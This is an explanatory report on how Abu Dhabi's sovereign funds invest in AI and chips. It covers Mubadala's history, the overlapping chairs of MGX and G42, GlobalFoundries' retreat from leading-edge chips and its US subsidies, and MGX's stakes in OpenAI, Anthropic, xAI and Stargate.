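# Mubadala Investment Company and the UAE's bets on AI compute and chips

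## Who owns what in Abu Dhabi, and why it invests in AI

Mubadala Investment Company is a sovereign investor, a fund that invests a state's money. It belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the one with most of the country's oil. Mubadala controls GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker. In 2024, Mubadala and G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI and cloud company, became the founding partners of an investment firm called MGX. Semafor reports that MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. G42 is also building a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus needs American chips, and the US government sets the terms for exporting them. Abu Dhabi therefore helps fund American AI while depending on American permission to build its own.

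### From petroleum to technology

Abu Dhabi's investment companies are older than its interest in AI. In 1984 the government created the International Petroleum Investment Company (IPIC) to get more from its oil wealth, mainly through stakes in foreign energy businesses. In 2002 it created Mubadala Development Company to build industries that would still earn money when oil did not. In June 2016, when oil cost less than half what it had two years earlier, the government announced that it would merge the two. In January 2017 it put both under a new parent, the present Mubadala Investment Company, which was much larger than Mubadala Development had been and also held IPIC's petroleum investments.

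Mubadala managed $385 billion at the end of 2025, 17% more than a year before, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's official press service. During the year it invested $39 billion and took $38 billion out of investments. Its average annual return was 10.7% over five years and 10.3% over ten. Since 2021 Mubadala has published only multi-year returns, not yearly revenue or profit, so outsiders cannot tell from its results how its AI holdings have done.

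Most of Mubadala's money is invested abroad. Asia Asset Management's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala’s assets grow 17% in 2025* puts 44% of the portfolio in North America, 24% in the UAE, 15% in Europe and 13% in the Asia-Pacific region. The North American share is worth about $170 billion, nearly twice what Mubadala holds at home. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*, counts more than 80 direct investments in the United States. Mubadala has a mission to diversify Abu Dhabi's own economy, and even the smaller domestic share is large for so small a place. The Media Office credits it with 5.7% of the emirate's non-oil output and, directly or indirectly, some 98,000 jobs.

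Khaldoon Al Mubarak has run Mubadala since 2002, according to his biography at the Milken Institute, an American think tank. Under him, the company turned to technology. It bought into the American chip designer AMD in 2007, an investment that led to GlobalFoundries. In 2020 it handed two of its own companies, the IT firm Injazat and the data-centre operator Khazna, to G42 and took a stake in G42. Al Mubarak is now vice-chairman of MGX and a director of G42, according to Mubadala Capital's *A partner of choice*. He also chairs the state nuclear power company and the Executive Affairs Authority, the agency that advises the UAE's president on strategy, and he is the president's special envoy to China. These posts make it hard to separate his role as an investor from his role as an official.

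American regulators have had the same difficulty. In May 2023 Mubadala Capital, the group's asset-management arm, agreed to buy about 70% of the New York investment firm Fortress from Japan's SoftBank. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for national security risks, looked closely at the UAE's ties with China and did not clear the deal until May 2024.

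### A small circle of chairmen

Two state funds and two companies matter most to Abu Dhabi's position in AI.

| Body | Owner | Chair | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | Government of Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Long-term investment of the emirate's surplus wealth; over $1 trillion by outside estimates |
| Mubadala | Government of Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed | Diversifying the economy through investments at home and abroad; $385 billion |
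| MGX | Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, with new capital from the government | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Investing in AI developers, data centres and chips |
| G42 | Shareholders include Mubadala, Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Building and running AI systems, cloud services and data centres |

Sheikh Tahnoon and Sheikh Mansour are brothers of Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi. Tahnoon holds many posts mostly because the ruler appoints the heads of the state's main institutions and has chosen close relatives. According to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, the previous president, Sheikh Khalifa, made Tahnoon national security adviser by decree in 2016, and Sheikh Mohamed made him deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi by decree in 2023. Tahnoon also became chair of ADIA in 2023.

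Personal interest seems to be part of why AI in particular became his responsibility, which family ties do not explain. Time dates his interest to 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. His post as national security adviser also gave him obvious reasons to want a role in G42, which was founded in 2018 and has businesses ranging from biotechnology to surveillance.

On 22 January 2024 the president established the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, with Tahnoon as chair. The National (2024), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the council would be responsible for policy and strategy on AI research, infrastructure and investment in the emirate. On 11 March the council announced that it had created MGX, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners and Tahnoon as chair, according to the UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Free Press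 Journal's *Abu Dhabi Launches MGX* added that the government would supply fresh capital, so MGX would not rely only on what its two partners already owned. Gulf Business' *Abu Dhabi pushes deeper into AI with new investment firm* put its expected size at more than $100 billion in assets.

The council probably formalized an existing plan rather than designing a fund of that size in seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) dates the idea to 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Abu Dhabi decided that it needed a dedicated investment vehicle for AI.

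Its powers also extend beyond investment. The law firm Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025) describes it as having an important role in regulating AI in Abu Dhabi as well as in developing policy. If so, the chairman of the emirate's AI regulator also chairs its largest AI company and the fund that invests alongside that company. This would be a conflict of interest in the United States or Europe, but Abu Dhabi designed the system this way. The arrangement has a practical advantage for foreign companies, which can settle policy, money and land with a handful of people.

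The boards overlap as much as the chairs do. The Abu Dhabi Media Office named five people at MGX's first board meeting: Tahnoon, Al Mubarak, the finance official Jassem Al Zaabi, G42's chief executive Peng Xiao, and MGX's own chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi. All but Al Idrissi also sit on G42's board, as the office listed it at the end of 2025. Al Idrissi came from Mubadala, where he ran direct investments. G42's board differs mainly in including Americans, among them Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Egon Durban of Silver Lake. MGX and G42 are separate companies, but with so many shared directors, each board almost certainly knows what the other decides.

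These arrangements can change. In January 2026 the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which oversees the emirate's main funds and its oil company, folded a state fund called ADQ into a newer one, L'imad. The Circuit's *L’imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds* puts ADQ's assets at $263 billion. Tahnoon, the president's brother, had chaired ADQ; L'imad's chairman is Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince and the president's son. Older profiles that put Tahnoon in charge of two sovereign funds are therefore out of date. He kept ADIA, and The National (2026) reported in May that he had chaired a meeting of its board. The reshuffle did not move MGX or G42. But foreign partners who rely on one man's favour might note that a single resolution took ADQ out of Tahnoon's control.

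### The reasons for the bet

Officials explain the UAE's investment in AI partly as a move away from oil. A white paper from the UAE Embassy (2024) in Washington describes the country as moving "from oil and gas to data and 'compute'", where compute means the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. The slogan has an economic idea behind it. An AI data centre needs mainly chips and a great deal of electricity, and its output can be sent to customers abroad by cable. A country with plenty of energy can therefore sell some of it as computing instead of as fuel, and can continue to do so after demand for the fuel has fallen.

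Abu Dhabi has capital and energy, including gas, sunshine and four nuclear reactors at Barakah that generate about a quarter of the UAE's electricity. *Mubadala CEO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Al Mubarak told a Semafor event in November 2026 that energy was not a worry, access to capital was acceptable and compute was the biggest challenge. Earlier that year he had said energy, chips and data centres were all in short supply, so his confidence about power is recent. The idea's appeal is still understandable, because Abu Dhabi can offer power and finance together, while developers elsewhere struggle to find them.

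The remaining reason is political. Al Mubarak, who is also the president's envoy to China, said at the same event that a country must choose between the United States and China, and that "we're betting on the US technology stack". The UAE has backed that bet with a promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* names ADIA, Mubadala and L'imad as the funds that will carry it out. Their combined assets are roughly $1.65 trillion, and a good part of that is already in America, so the pledge can hardly be all new money from them. Some of it must be reinvested proceeds or come from other investors. The relationship with the United States is at least as valuable to Abu Dhabi as the investments. The UAE is a small state near Iran, and it has good reason to want the United States to have something to lose there, such as data centres full of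 American chips running American companies' models.

Abu Dhabi has also tried to develop its own AI. The federal government announced a national AI strategy in October 2017 and appointed Omar Al Olama as minister of state for artificial intelligence, the first such post in the world. Two years later Abu Dhabi founded a research university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). In 2023 the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon, a family of language models that anyone could download and that for a time led a public ranking of open models. The same year a G42 company, MBZUAI and the American chip firm Cerebras released Jais, a model for Arabic and English. Jais filled a gap, since most models at the time handled Arabic poorly. Neither Falcon nor Jais now competes with the leading American or Chinese models, which helps to explain why Abu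 Dhabi invests its large sums in models built by others.

### Grounds for doubt

The UAE has roughly eleven million residents, and The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* gives the planned size of G42's campus as 5 gigawatts (5 billion watts), or about 450 watts of computing per resident. Local hospitals, banks and ministries will use far less than that, so the campus makes sense only if foreign companies rent most of the capacity. Those companies can also build in Texas, or wherever else power becomes available. Defenders of the plan would fairly answer that the oil industry never depended on local demand either, but oil has to come from where it is found, while computing can be supplied from anywhere with a good connection.

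Dependence on foreign chips is a more serious weakness. Abu Dhabi controls its energy and money, but compute, which Al Mubarak himself calls scarce, depends on processors that American companies design and nobody in the UAE can make. Owning GlobalFoundries does not help, because it does not manufacture the leading-edge chips that AI requires. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 can buy advanced chips without an export licence, the US government's permission for a particular sale, only until about April 2027. Because a data centre takes years to pay for itself, investors have to account for the risk that the next generation of chips will not arrive, which sovereign capital cannot remove.

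Al Mubarak also expects an AI winter, a period when investment and enthusiasm dry up. When asked about it in November, he said it "could be a nice pleasant winter". A fund that measures its returns over ten years can wait out a mild one, but a harsh one would reduce both the value of Abu Dhabi's shares in AI companies and the rent from its data centres, because both depend on the same customers continuing to spend.

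The 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran turned a theoretical risk into a specific one when Iran threatened the $30 billion Stargate site that OpenAI is to use in Abu Dhabi, as The Next Web reports. A building in the Gulf is exposed to missiles in a way that shares in an American laboratory are not. The state funds kept investing despite the fighting. Zawya's *UAE’s Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026* cites figures from the research firm Global SWF that put Gulf funds' commitments for the half-year at $53.9 billion across 108 transactions, with Mubadala in first place. These totals are better evidence of the funds' willingness to invest than of the campus's safety, since a fund with 44% of its portfolio in North America can keep buying whatever happens at home.

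## GlobalFoundries, the chipmaker Mubadala built

GlobalFoundries is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design. It is based in Malta, in upstate New York, and runs factories in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Mubadala owns nearly three-quarters of it. GlobalFoundries is Abu Dhabi's oldest large investment in chips, and it began as an attempt to own chip manufacturing, long before the emirate started buying shares in AI companies.

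### From AMD's factories to a foundry

In November 2007 Mubadala paid $622 million for about 8% of AMD, which then both designed and made processors. AMD needed the money because it had spent $5.4 billion on the graphics company ATI a year earlier, and its rival Intel could spread the cost of each new factory over far more chips. AMD's factories had become a burden to the company, but they attracted Abu Dhabi, which wanted an industry as well as a shareholding.

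Abu Dhabi's government set up the Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC) in 2008 to invest in chipmaking. That October, ATIC and AMD agreed to split AMD in two. AMD kept the design business, while its factories in Dresden and its plan for another in New York went to a new company, which opened in March 2009 and soon took the name GlobalFoundries. ATIC put $1.4 billion into the new company, paid AMD $700 million, and promised at least $3.6 billion more over five years. GlobalFoundries also took over about $1.2 billion of AMD's debt. Mubadala spent $314 million to raise its own stake in AMD to about 19%. The government moved ATIC under Mubadala in 2011, and AMD gave up its last shares in GlobalFoundries in 2012.

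GlobalFoundries depended on one customer, AMD, which made it fragile. To fix this, ATIC agreed in 2009 to buy the Singapore foundry Chartered Semiconductor for about $1.8 billion, or $3.9 billion including debt, and merged it into GlobalFoundries. Chartered brought working factories and many other customers.

In a deal that closed in 2015, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion over three years to take over its loss-making chip business. GlobalFoundries received plants in New York and Vermont, thousands of patents, experienced engineers and a ten-year contract to supply IBM's server processors. It also inherited IBM's work for the American military, which later mattered a good deal in Washington.

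### The retreat from 7 nanometres

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The number no longer measures any particular part of a chip, but a smaller one still means more transistors in the same area and less electricity for each calculation. Leading-edge chips are made with the newest and densest process. In 2018 that was the 7-nanometre process, which GlobalFoundries was preparing to use in Malta, New York.

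GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process on 27 August 2018. Thomas Caulfield, who had become chief executive that March, estimated that it would take another $2 billion to $4 billion to build enough 7-nanometre capacity to make a profit. The 5- and 3-nanometre generations would have cost even more. The company's main 7-nanometre customers were AMD and IBM. AMD had already engaged TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry, for some of its 7-nanometre chips, and it now gave TSMC all of them. IBM turned to Samsung. Had GlobalFoundries continued, it would have had to fill a very expensive factory with part of AMD's orders and IBM's modest volumes, while TSMC could fill its own with Apple's phone chips.

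The timing explains why GlobalFoundries makes no AI processors. Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2017, the V100, used a 12-nanometre process, which is about the most advanced GlobalFoundries has reached. Its 2020 successor, the A100, used TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and later AI chips have used denser ones. GlobalFoundries could still make an AI processor at 12 nanometres, but the chip would need so much more silicon and power for the same work that no data-centre operator would want it.

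The decision is easy to defend financially. The company lost about $1.4 billion in each of 2019 and 2020, even without the cost of a new generation, and made about $1.4 billion in 2022. The argument against it depends on hindsight, because a leading-edge foundry outside Taiwan would be enormously valuable today, particularly to Abu Dhabi, which is short of compute. But GlobalFoundries would have had to win Nvidia's orders from TSMC, which Samsung and Intel have found very hard to do with more money. Even success would not have secured chips for Abu Dhabi, since processors made in New York would still need the US government's permission to be exported.

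IBM sued GlobalFoundries for $2.5 billion in 2021, arguing that the company had taken $1.5 billion from IBM and then broken a promise to develop the next generations of chips. They settled in January 2025 on undisclosed terms. GlobalFoundries also announced a $10 billion factory in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2017, but closed it in 2020 before it had made any chips. In July 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel was exploring a purchase of GlobalFoundries for about $30 billion, but no deal followed and Mubadala took the company public instead.

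### From sole owner to 73%

GlobalFoundries listed on Nasdaq in October 2021 at $47 a share. The offering raised about $2.6 billion, which the company and Mubadala shared, and left Mubadala with about 89% of the company. A further sale in May 2024 reduced its stake to about 82%.

Mubadala sold faster in 2026. In March it offered 20 million shares at $42 each, and GlobalFoundries bought back another $300 million of stock from it, according to GlobalFoundries' pricing announcement (2026). Mubadala's *Schedule 13G* (2026), a filing with the US stock market regulator, put its stake at 77.05% on 31 March. The share price then doubled. In late May Mubadala sold a block of 22 million shares for about $1.8 billion, according to *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares for $1.8 Billion* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, its law firm on the sale. EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala capitalizes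 on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale* interprets the sale as taking advantage of a rally rather than starting an exit, and quotes a Mubadala executive who called the fund "highly committed" to GlobalFoundries' direction.

Mubadala's next filing, *Schedule 13G* (2026), reports a holding of 399,573,756 shares on 30 June, or 72.82% of the 548.7 million in issue. This equals the March holding minus the 22 million shares in the block and about 1.5 million sold in April.

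A GlobalFoundries director bought shares on 5 November at an average of $37.48, according to *GlobalFoundries (NASDAQ:GFS) Director Ganesh Moorthy Acquires 2,500 Shares of Company Stock* (Walen, 2026). At that price, Mubadala's 399.6 million shares were worth about $15 billion, roughly 4% of its total assets at the end of 2025. They would have been worth about $34.5 billion at $86.30, the price at which bankers marketed the May block. At the November price, that block would have brought in only about $825 million, so Mubadala gained around $1 billion by selling in May.

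The November price is also about a fifth below the 2021 listing price, despite five years of heavy spending on AI. GlobalFoundries paid its first dividend, 12 cents a share, in July 2026. Each payment of that size brings Mubadala about $48 million, so most of what Abu Dhabi gets back from the company will depend on when it sells.

### Why Washington funds a foreign-owned chipmaker

American officials care less about who owns GlobalFoundries than about where its factories are. During the pandemic, a shortage of fairly ordinary chips shut down car plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with GlobalFoundries* lists the company as one of only four outside China that can make current and mature chips on a similar scale, and the only one headquartered in the United States. It is legally registered in the Cayman Islands, though, and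 its controlling shareholder is a foreign government. But if Washington wanted a large American supplier of such chips quickly, it had few alternatives.

GlobalFoundries' factories in New York and Vermont both hold Trusted Foundry accreditation, which allows them to make sensitive chips for the Defense Department, according to Semiconductor Digest. An accredited plant must control who handles a chip and its design at every stage, so that nobody can copy or tamper with it. American security rules also normally require a foreign owner to sign an agreement that shuts it out of classified work, often by having American citizens with security clearances oversee that work. CFIUS also reviewed the IBM deal for security risks before it closed. These rules should allow Mubadala to collect profits from the plants without learning what the Pentagon orders there. They also mean that Abu Dhabi has much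 less access to American technology than its controlling 73% stake would suggest.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for sending a Chinese company on a restricted list $17 million of wafers without a licence. GlobalFoundries had reported the shipments itself and blamed a data-entry error. Later that month the department gave it one of the larger awards under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking in the United States.

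The award of up to $1.5 billion supports a new factory in Malta, an expansion of the existing one for carmakers' chips and the modernisation of the Vermont plant. The government pays it out as the company reaches agreed milestones. *GlobalFoundries (New York)*, from NIST, the standards agency that administers the money, gives a total of $1.587 billion. That includes another $12 million for training workers and $75 million for a packaging and photonics centre, which Area Development's *GlobalFoundries Expands Malta, New York, Manufacturing Operations* describes. New York State promised more than $550 million of its own.

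In June 2025 GlobalFoundries said it would invest $16 billion in the United States. About $13 billion was for its American factories, roughly what it had already planned when it won the federal award, and $3 billion was for research. Two months later it completed its purchase of MIPS, a Californian company that licenses designs for processor cores, the parts of a chip that carry out instructions. Customers can now license a core from GlobalFoundries and pay it to manufacture the chip. MIPS aims its designs at cars, robots and industrial machines, so the purchase did not bring GlobalFoundries back into competition for data-centre processors.

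### Subsidies in exchange for shares

The Trump administration has started asking companies for equity in return for federal support. In 2025 it took about 10% of Intel in return for subsidies, and in July 2026 it offered seven smaller awards on similar terms. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) quotes NIST as requiring a "minority, non-controlling equity stake" from each recipient. It also notes that Todd Young, a Republican senator who helped write the CHIPS Act, had objected to the Intel deal, saying Congress never meant the law to make the government a major shareholder.

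GlobalFoundries has two such awards. A grant of up to $375 million for a foundry that makes parts for quantum computers became final in September, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries*. Another $300 million is for silicon photonics, chips that carry data as light instead of electrical signals. Circuit's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries secures $300M U.S. funding for AI chip technology* puts the government's stake for the photonics money at about 1%, and the first announcement of the quantum award also mentioned a stake of about 1%.

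Dina (2026), in *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*, reports that the chief executive, Tim Breen, put the government's holding at 3% before the latest agreement, more than the 2% that two stakes of 1% would make. The difference probably comes from the number of shares issued. In September GlobalFoundries issued 9.9 million shares to the government, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GlobalFoundries Q3 2026* (2026). These shares make up 1.8% of the enlarged company. If they were all for the quantum award, which became final that month, the photonics shares still to come would bring the total to nearly 3%. The quantum stake may have grown because the share price fell after the first announcement, so the same sum bought more shares.

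On that reading, the government got a good deal. GlobalFoundries recorded a $441 million charge for the September shares, more than the whole quantum grant.

The rise from 3% to 7% comes from an October agreement that gives the Commerce Department about 4% more of the company. On the same day, the department let GlobalFoundries redirect $955 million of its 2024 award to photonics, packaging and silicon-germanium, a material for very fast communications chips. The company's release, carried in Design & Reuse's *GlobalFoundries selected to operate two new semiconductor fabs in New York*, calls the equity a separate agreement. Ehsan (2026), in *Japan Is Putting Up to $21 Billion Into New GlobalFoundries Chip Plants*, treats it as given in exchange for the redirected money. The amounts are similar, since 4% of the company was worth roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion at that autumn's share prices.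 In effect, the government seems to have turned much of a grant into a share purchase.

All of this makes Mubadala's share of the company smaller even if it sells nothing more.

| Stage | Shares in issue | Mubadala | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 548.7 million | 72.8% | None |
| After the September issue | 558.6 million | 71.5% | 1.8% |
| Once the government holds 7% | About 590 million | About 68% | 7% |

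The last row assumes that the company issues new shares only to the government. The finance chief expects about 600 million fully diluted shares from 2027, a count that includes shares the company may have to issue later (Johansen 2026, *GlobalFoundries Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Mubadala's 399.6 million shares would then be about 67% of the total. They would be worth $15 billion at the November price, and Mubadala could sell almost 100 million more without losing its majority.

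The dilution may be worth accepting for Abu Dhabi. A government that owns 7% of GlobalFoundries loses money if it harms the company, and will find it harder to treat the main shareholder as a security problem.

### Japan's factories and TSMC's interposers

The October agreement accompanied a much larger one. Japan has promised to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal, and up to $21 billion of that will pay for two new factories in Malta. According to Dina, the American government and Japanese interests will own the plants jointly and GlobalFoundries will run them. The first should cost about $10 billion and open in 2029. The partners will decide before the end of 2028 whether to build the second, which would cost about the same.

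Every year, each factory would process about 900,000 wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. GlobalFoundries shipped 647,000 wafers in the third quarter of 2026, or about 2.6 million a year at that rate, so the two factories would increase its output by about 70%. Ehsan lists Apple, Renesas, Cirrus Logic and General Motors among the companies that plan to use the factories for power, radio, sensor and similar chips. These chips rely on mature processes, and the factories will not make AI processors.

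GlobalFoundries will earn fees for its technology, for supervising construction and for running the plants, plus a share of the plants' operating earnings. Its executives expect the fees to last at least 20 years. Breen told investors that the profit on each wafer should be comparable to what the company would make if it had built the factories itself. Ehsan is more cautious, because the company has not disclosed the fees and an operator gives up the extra profit that an owner makes when a factory is full. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the contract. But the risk to Mubadala is clearly smaller than it was in 2009, when Abu Dhabi paid for the New York expansion and then bore the losses. This time other governments are providing the money, and Mubadala keeps most of what GlobalFoundries earns.

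A five-year, $2 billion contract with TSMC brings GlobalFoundries closer to AI. The company will make silicon interposers in Malta, with large-scale production from the first half of 2028. An AI processor spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so manufacturers place stacks of fast memory right beside it. The two are linked by thousands of connections too fine for an ordinary circuit board. An interposer is a thin piece of silicon beneath the processor and memory that carries this wiring, with vertical channels that link the chips to the board below. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS, and KSL's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC* describes such packaging as a major constraint on the supply of AI chips.

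An interposer of this type is mostly wiring, not transistors, so older equipment can make it. This allows GlobalFoundries to supply a part for the world's most advanced processors even though it abandoned 7 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* accurately calls GlobalFoundries TSMC's subcontractor, since TSMC still makes the processors and deals with the customers. TSMC will also pay part of the cost of the new equipment. The contract averages $400 million a year over five years, about 5% of GlobalFoundries' present revenue.

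GlobalFoundries makes silicon photonics chips, which use light to move the huge amounts of data that pass between processors in AI data centres. Light carries data over distance with less wasted power than copper wire. The company expects about $500 million in silicon photonics sales in 2026 and an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of 2027, according to Johansen. Its communications and data-centre business grew 81% in a year, to about 17% of revenue. Mubadala's chipmaker cannot make the AI processors themselves, but it profits from AI spending by supplying the connections between them.

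## MGX's stakes in AI developers and data centres

Mubadala owns most of GlobalFoundries, but MGX, the firm it founded with G42, usually buys small stakes in companies that others control. MGX invests alongside many others in very large funding rounds and shares the cost of data centres with partners. The large sums associated with its name therefore come mostly from others.

### How MGX raises its money

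In 2026 MGX added outside investors' money to the state's. Its first fund closed that summer at $49 billion, above its $45 billion target, and had already backed 14 companies, according to Chowdhry in *MGX Confirms Fund I Closes At $49 Billion*. Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that the contributors include regional sovereign funds, pension funds and large institutions. Some of the outside money therefore probably belongs to Gulf governments.

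The $49 billion is the most that investors have committed to supply. In a fund like this, the manager calls for the cash in stages as it finds things to buy, and MGX has not published how much it has called. Semafor reports that MGX aims to complete about $10 billion of deals a year. At that pace, the fund would last about five years.

MGX still aims to reach more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. Rising share prices also increase assets, so MGX could get a good part of the way there without raising more money.

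Official announcements tend to blur these differences. In September 2026 Abu Dhabi's financial centre, ADGM, announced more than $100 billion of AI capital. Dina (2026) points out in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* that the announcement described the sum as "deployed" in one place and "held" in another, and that roughly half of it was MGX's fund. Some of that half may still have been in pension funds' bank accounts.

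Because MGX has taken outside money, it must earn a return for investors who have no interest in Abu Dhabi's foreign policy. The outside money also creates a conflict of interest. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists Khazna, G42's data-centre operator, among the fund's holdings. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, and a price that suits G42 may be a bad one for the fund's investors.

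### The main holdings

MGX rarely discloses what it pays. The table gives the size of each whole round or deal, which is usually the only public number.

| Company | Date | Whole round or deal | MGX's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion, valuing the company at $157 billion | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Up to $40 billion, at $300 billion | Not disclosed |
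| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion, at $852 billion | Not disclosed; one of several co-leaders |
| xAI | December 2024 | $6 billion | Not disclosed |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | Not disclosed; xAI shares later became SpaceX shares |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion, at $380 billion | Not disclosed; one of several co-leaders |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion, at $965 billion | Not disclosed |
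| Anthropic | November 2026 | Stock market listing at $83 a share | At least 1.1% of the company in total |
| Altera | September 2025 | 51% of the company, valued at $8.7 billion | Not disclosed; bought with Silver Lake |
| TikTok's US joint venture | January 2026 | Valued at about $14 billion | 15% |

The seven private rounds for OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic total about $290 billion, nearly six times the size of MGX's fund, so most of the money must have come from other investors. These totals can overstate what the companies received at the time, since part of OpenAI's $122 billion depended on conditions it had yet to meet.

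SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and paid in its own shares. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the Saudi company Humain had invested $3 billion in xAI and that its stake became SpaceX stock. MGX's xAI shares should have converted on the same terms. SpaceX went public in June, so MGX now owns part of a listed rocket and satellite company that also develops AI models.

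Altera makes chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Silver Lake and MGX bought 51% of the company from Intel, for roughly $4.4 billion between them at the valuation given in Khan's *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals*. The TikTok venture runs the app's American business, which Congress had ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell or shut down. The venture is the only holding in the table for which MGX's exact share is public, and an MGX executive sits on its seven-member board.

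MGX does not regard its stakes in three rival labs as a conflict. According to Semafor, its investment chief sees OpenAI as strongest with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. The labs overlap more than this suggests, since all three sell coding tools and compete for the same engineers and chips. A simpler reason to own all three is that nobody knows which will win.

### Working out the Anthropic stake

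Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day on Nasdaq. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that, based on that price, MGX put its unrealised gain (the gain on shares it had not sold) at about $20 billion. This figure can be used to estimate how much of Anthropic MGX owns.

The calculation requires the value of all of Anthropic. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company before the listing, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The listing and a private sale on the same terms added more than a billion shares. About 18 billion shares at $97.17 each are worth roughly $1.75 trillion.

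MGX's holding must be worth at least its $20 billion gain, because the gain is the holding's value minus its cost, and the cost cannot be negative. At a company valuation of $1.75 trillion, that is a stake of at least 1.1%, or about 206 million shares.

The real stake is larger, because the gain excludes what MGX paid. If MGX had bought its whole stake at February's valuation of $380 billion, each dollar would have grown to about $4.60, ignoring new shares issued since. A $20 billion gain would then mean that MGX had spent about $5.6 billion and owned 1.5%. At May's valuation of $965 billion, the same gain would have required about $25 billion, half the fund, and a stake of about 2.5%. The stake seems most likely to be between 1% and 2%.

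Mubadala's earlier investment in Anthropic could push the estimate towards the bottom of that range. In March 2024 a Mubadala subsidiary paid about $500 million for Anthropic shares that had belonged to FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. EnterpriseAM overlooks this purchase when it calls Qatar's sovereign fund the only known Middle Eastern backer of Anthropic before February 2026. Varghese writes that MGX already held a stake when it co-led that month's funding round. If Mubadala had transferred the FTX shares to MGX, they would account for much of the gain at very little cost.

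According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the shares fell to $88.91 the next day, which cut MGX's paper gain by at least $1.7 billion. By early December they had climbed to about $120, which raised the gain to almost $25 billion or more.

### Stargate, Aligned and the French campus

Abu Dhabi's first big discussions with OpenAI were about chip plants. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to Sheikh Tahnoon and others about a network of plants that could cost as much as $7 trillion. Nobody built the plants, and in October 2024 MGX bought shares in OpenAI instead.

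In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate, a joint venture to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. They named MGX as one of the four initial equity funders, so it would own part of the venture. SoftBank was to handle the finance and OpenAI the operations. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, citing the news site The Information, puts the initial commitments of MGX and Oracle at about $7 billion each, and the stakes of SoftBank and OpenAI at about 40% each.

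There is no public evidence that MGX has paid in its $7 billion. The Information reported in early 2026 that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any of OpenAI's data centres. OpenAI kept using the name Stargate for sites it arranged separately with other companies. At the largest early site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle leases them and installs the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle. The first buildings there began operating in 2025.

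Abu Dhabi owns part of this construction through other investments. Mubadala Capital co-led a $1.4 billion funding round for Crusoe in October 2025. MGX's fund has also backed Vantage Data Centers, which is building a Stargate site in Wisconsin. MGX's exposure to Stargate may therefore come more from these companies and its OpenAI shares than from the joint venture.

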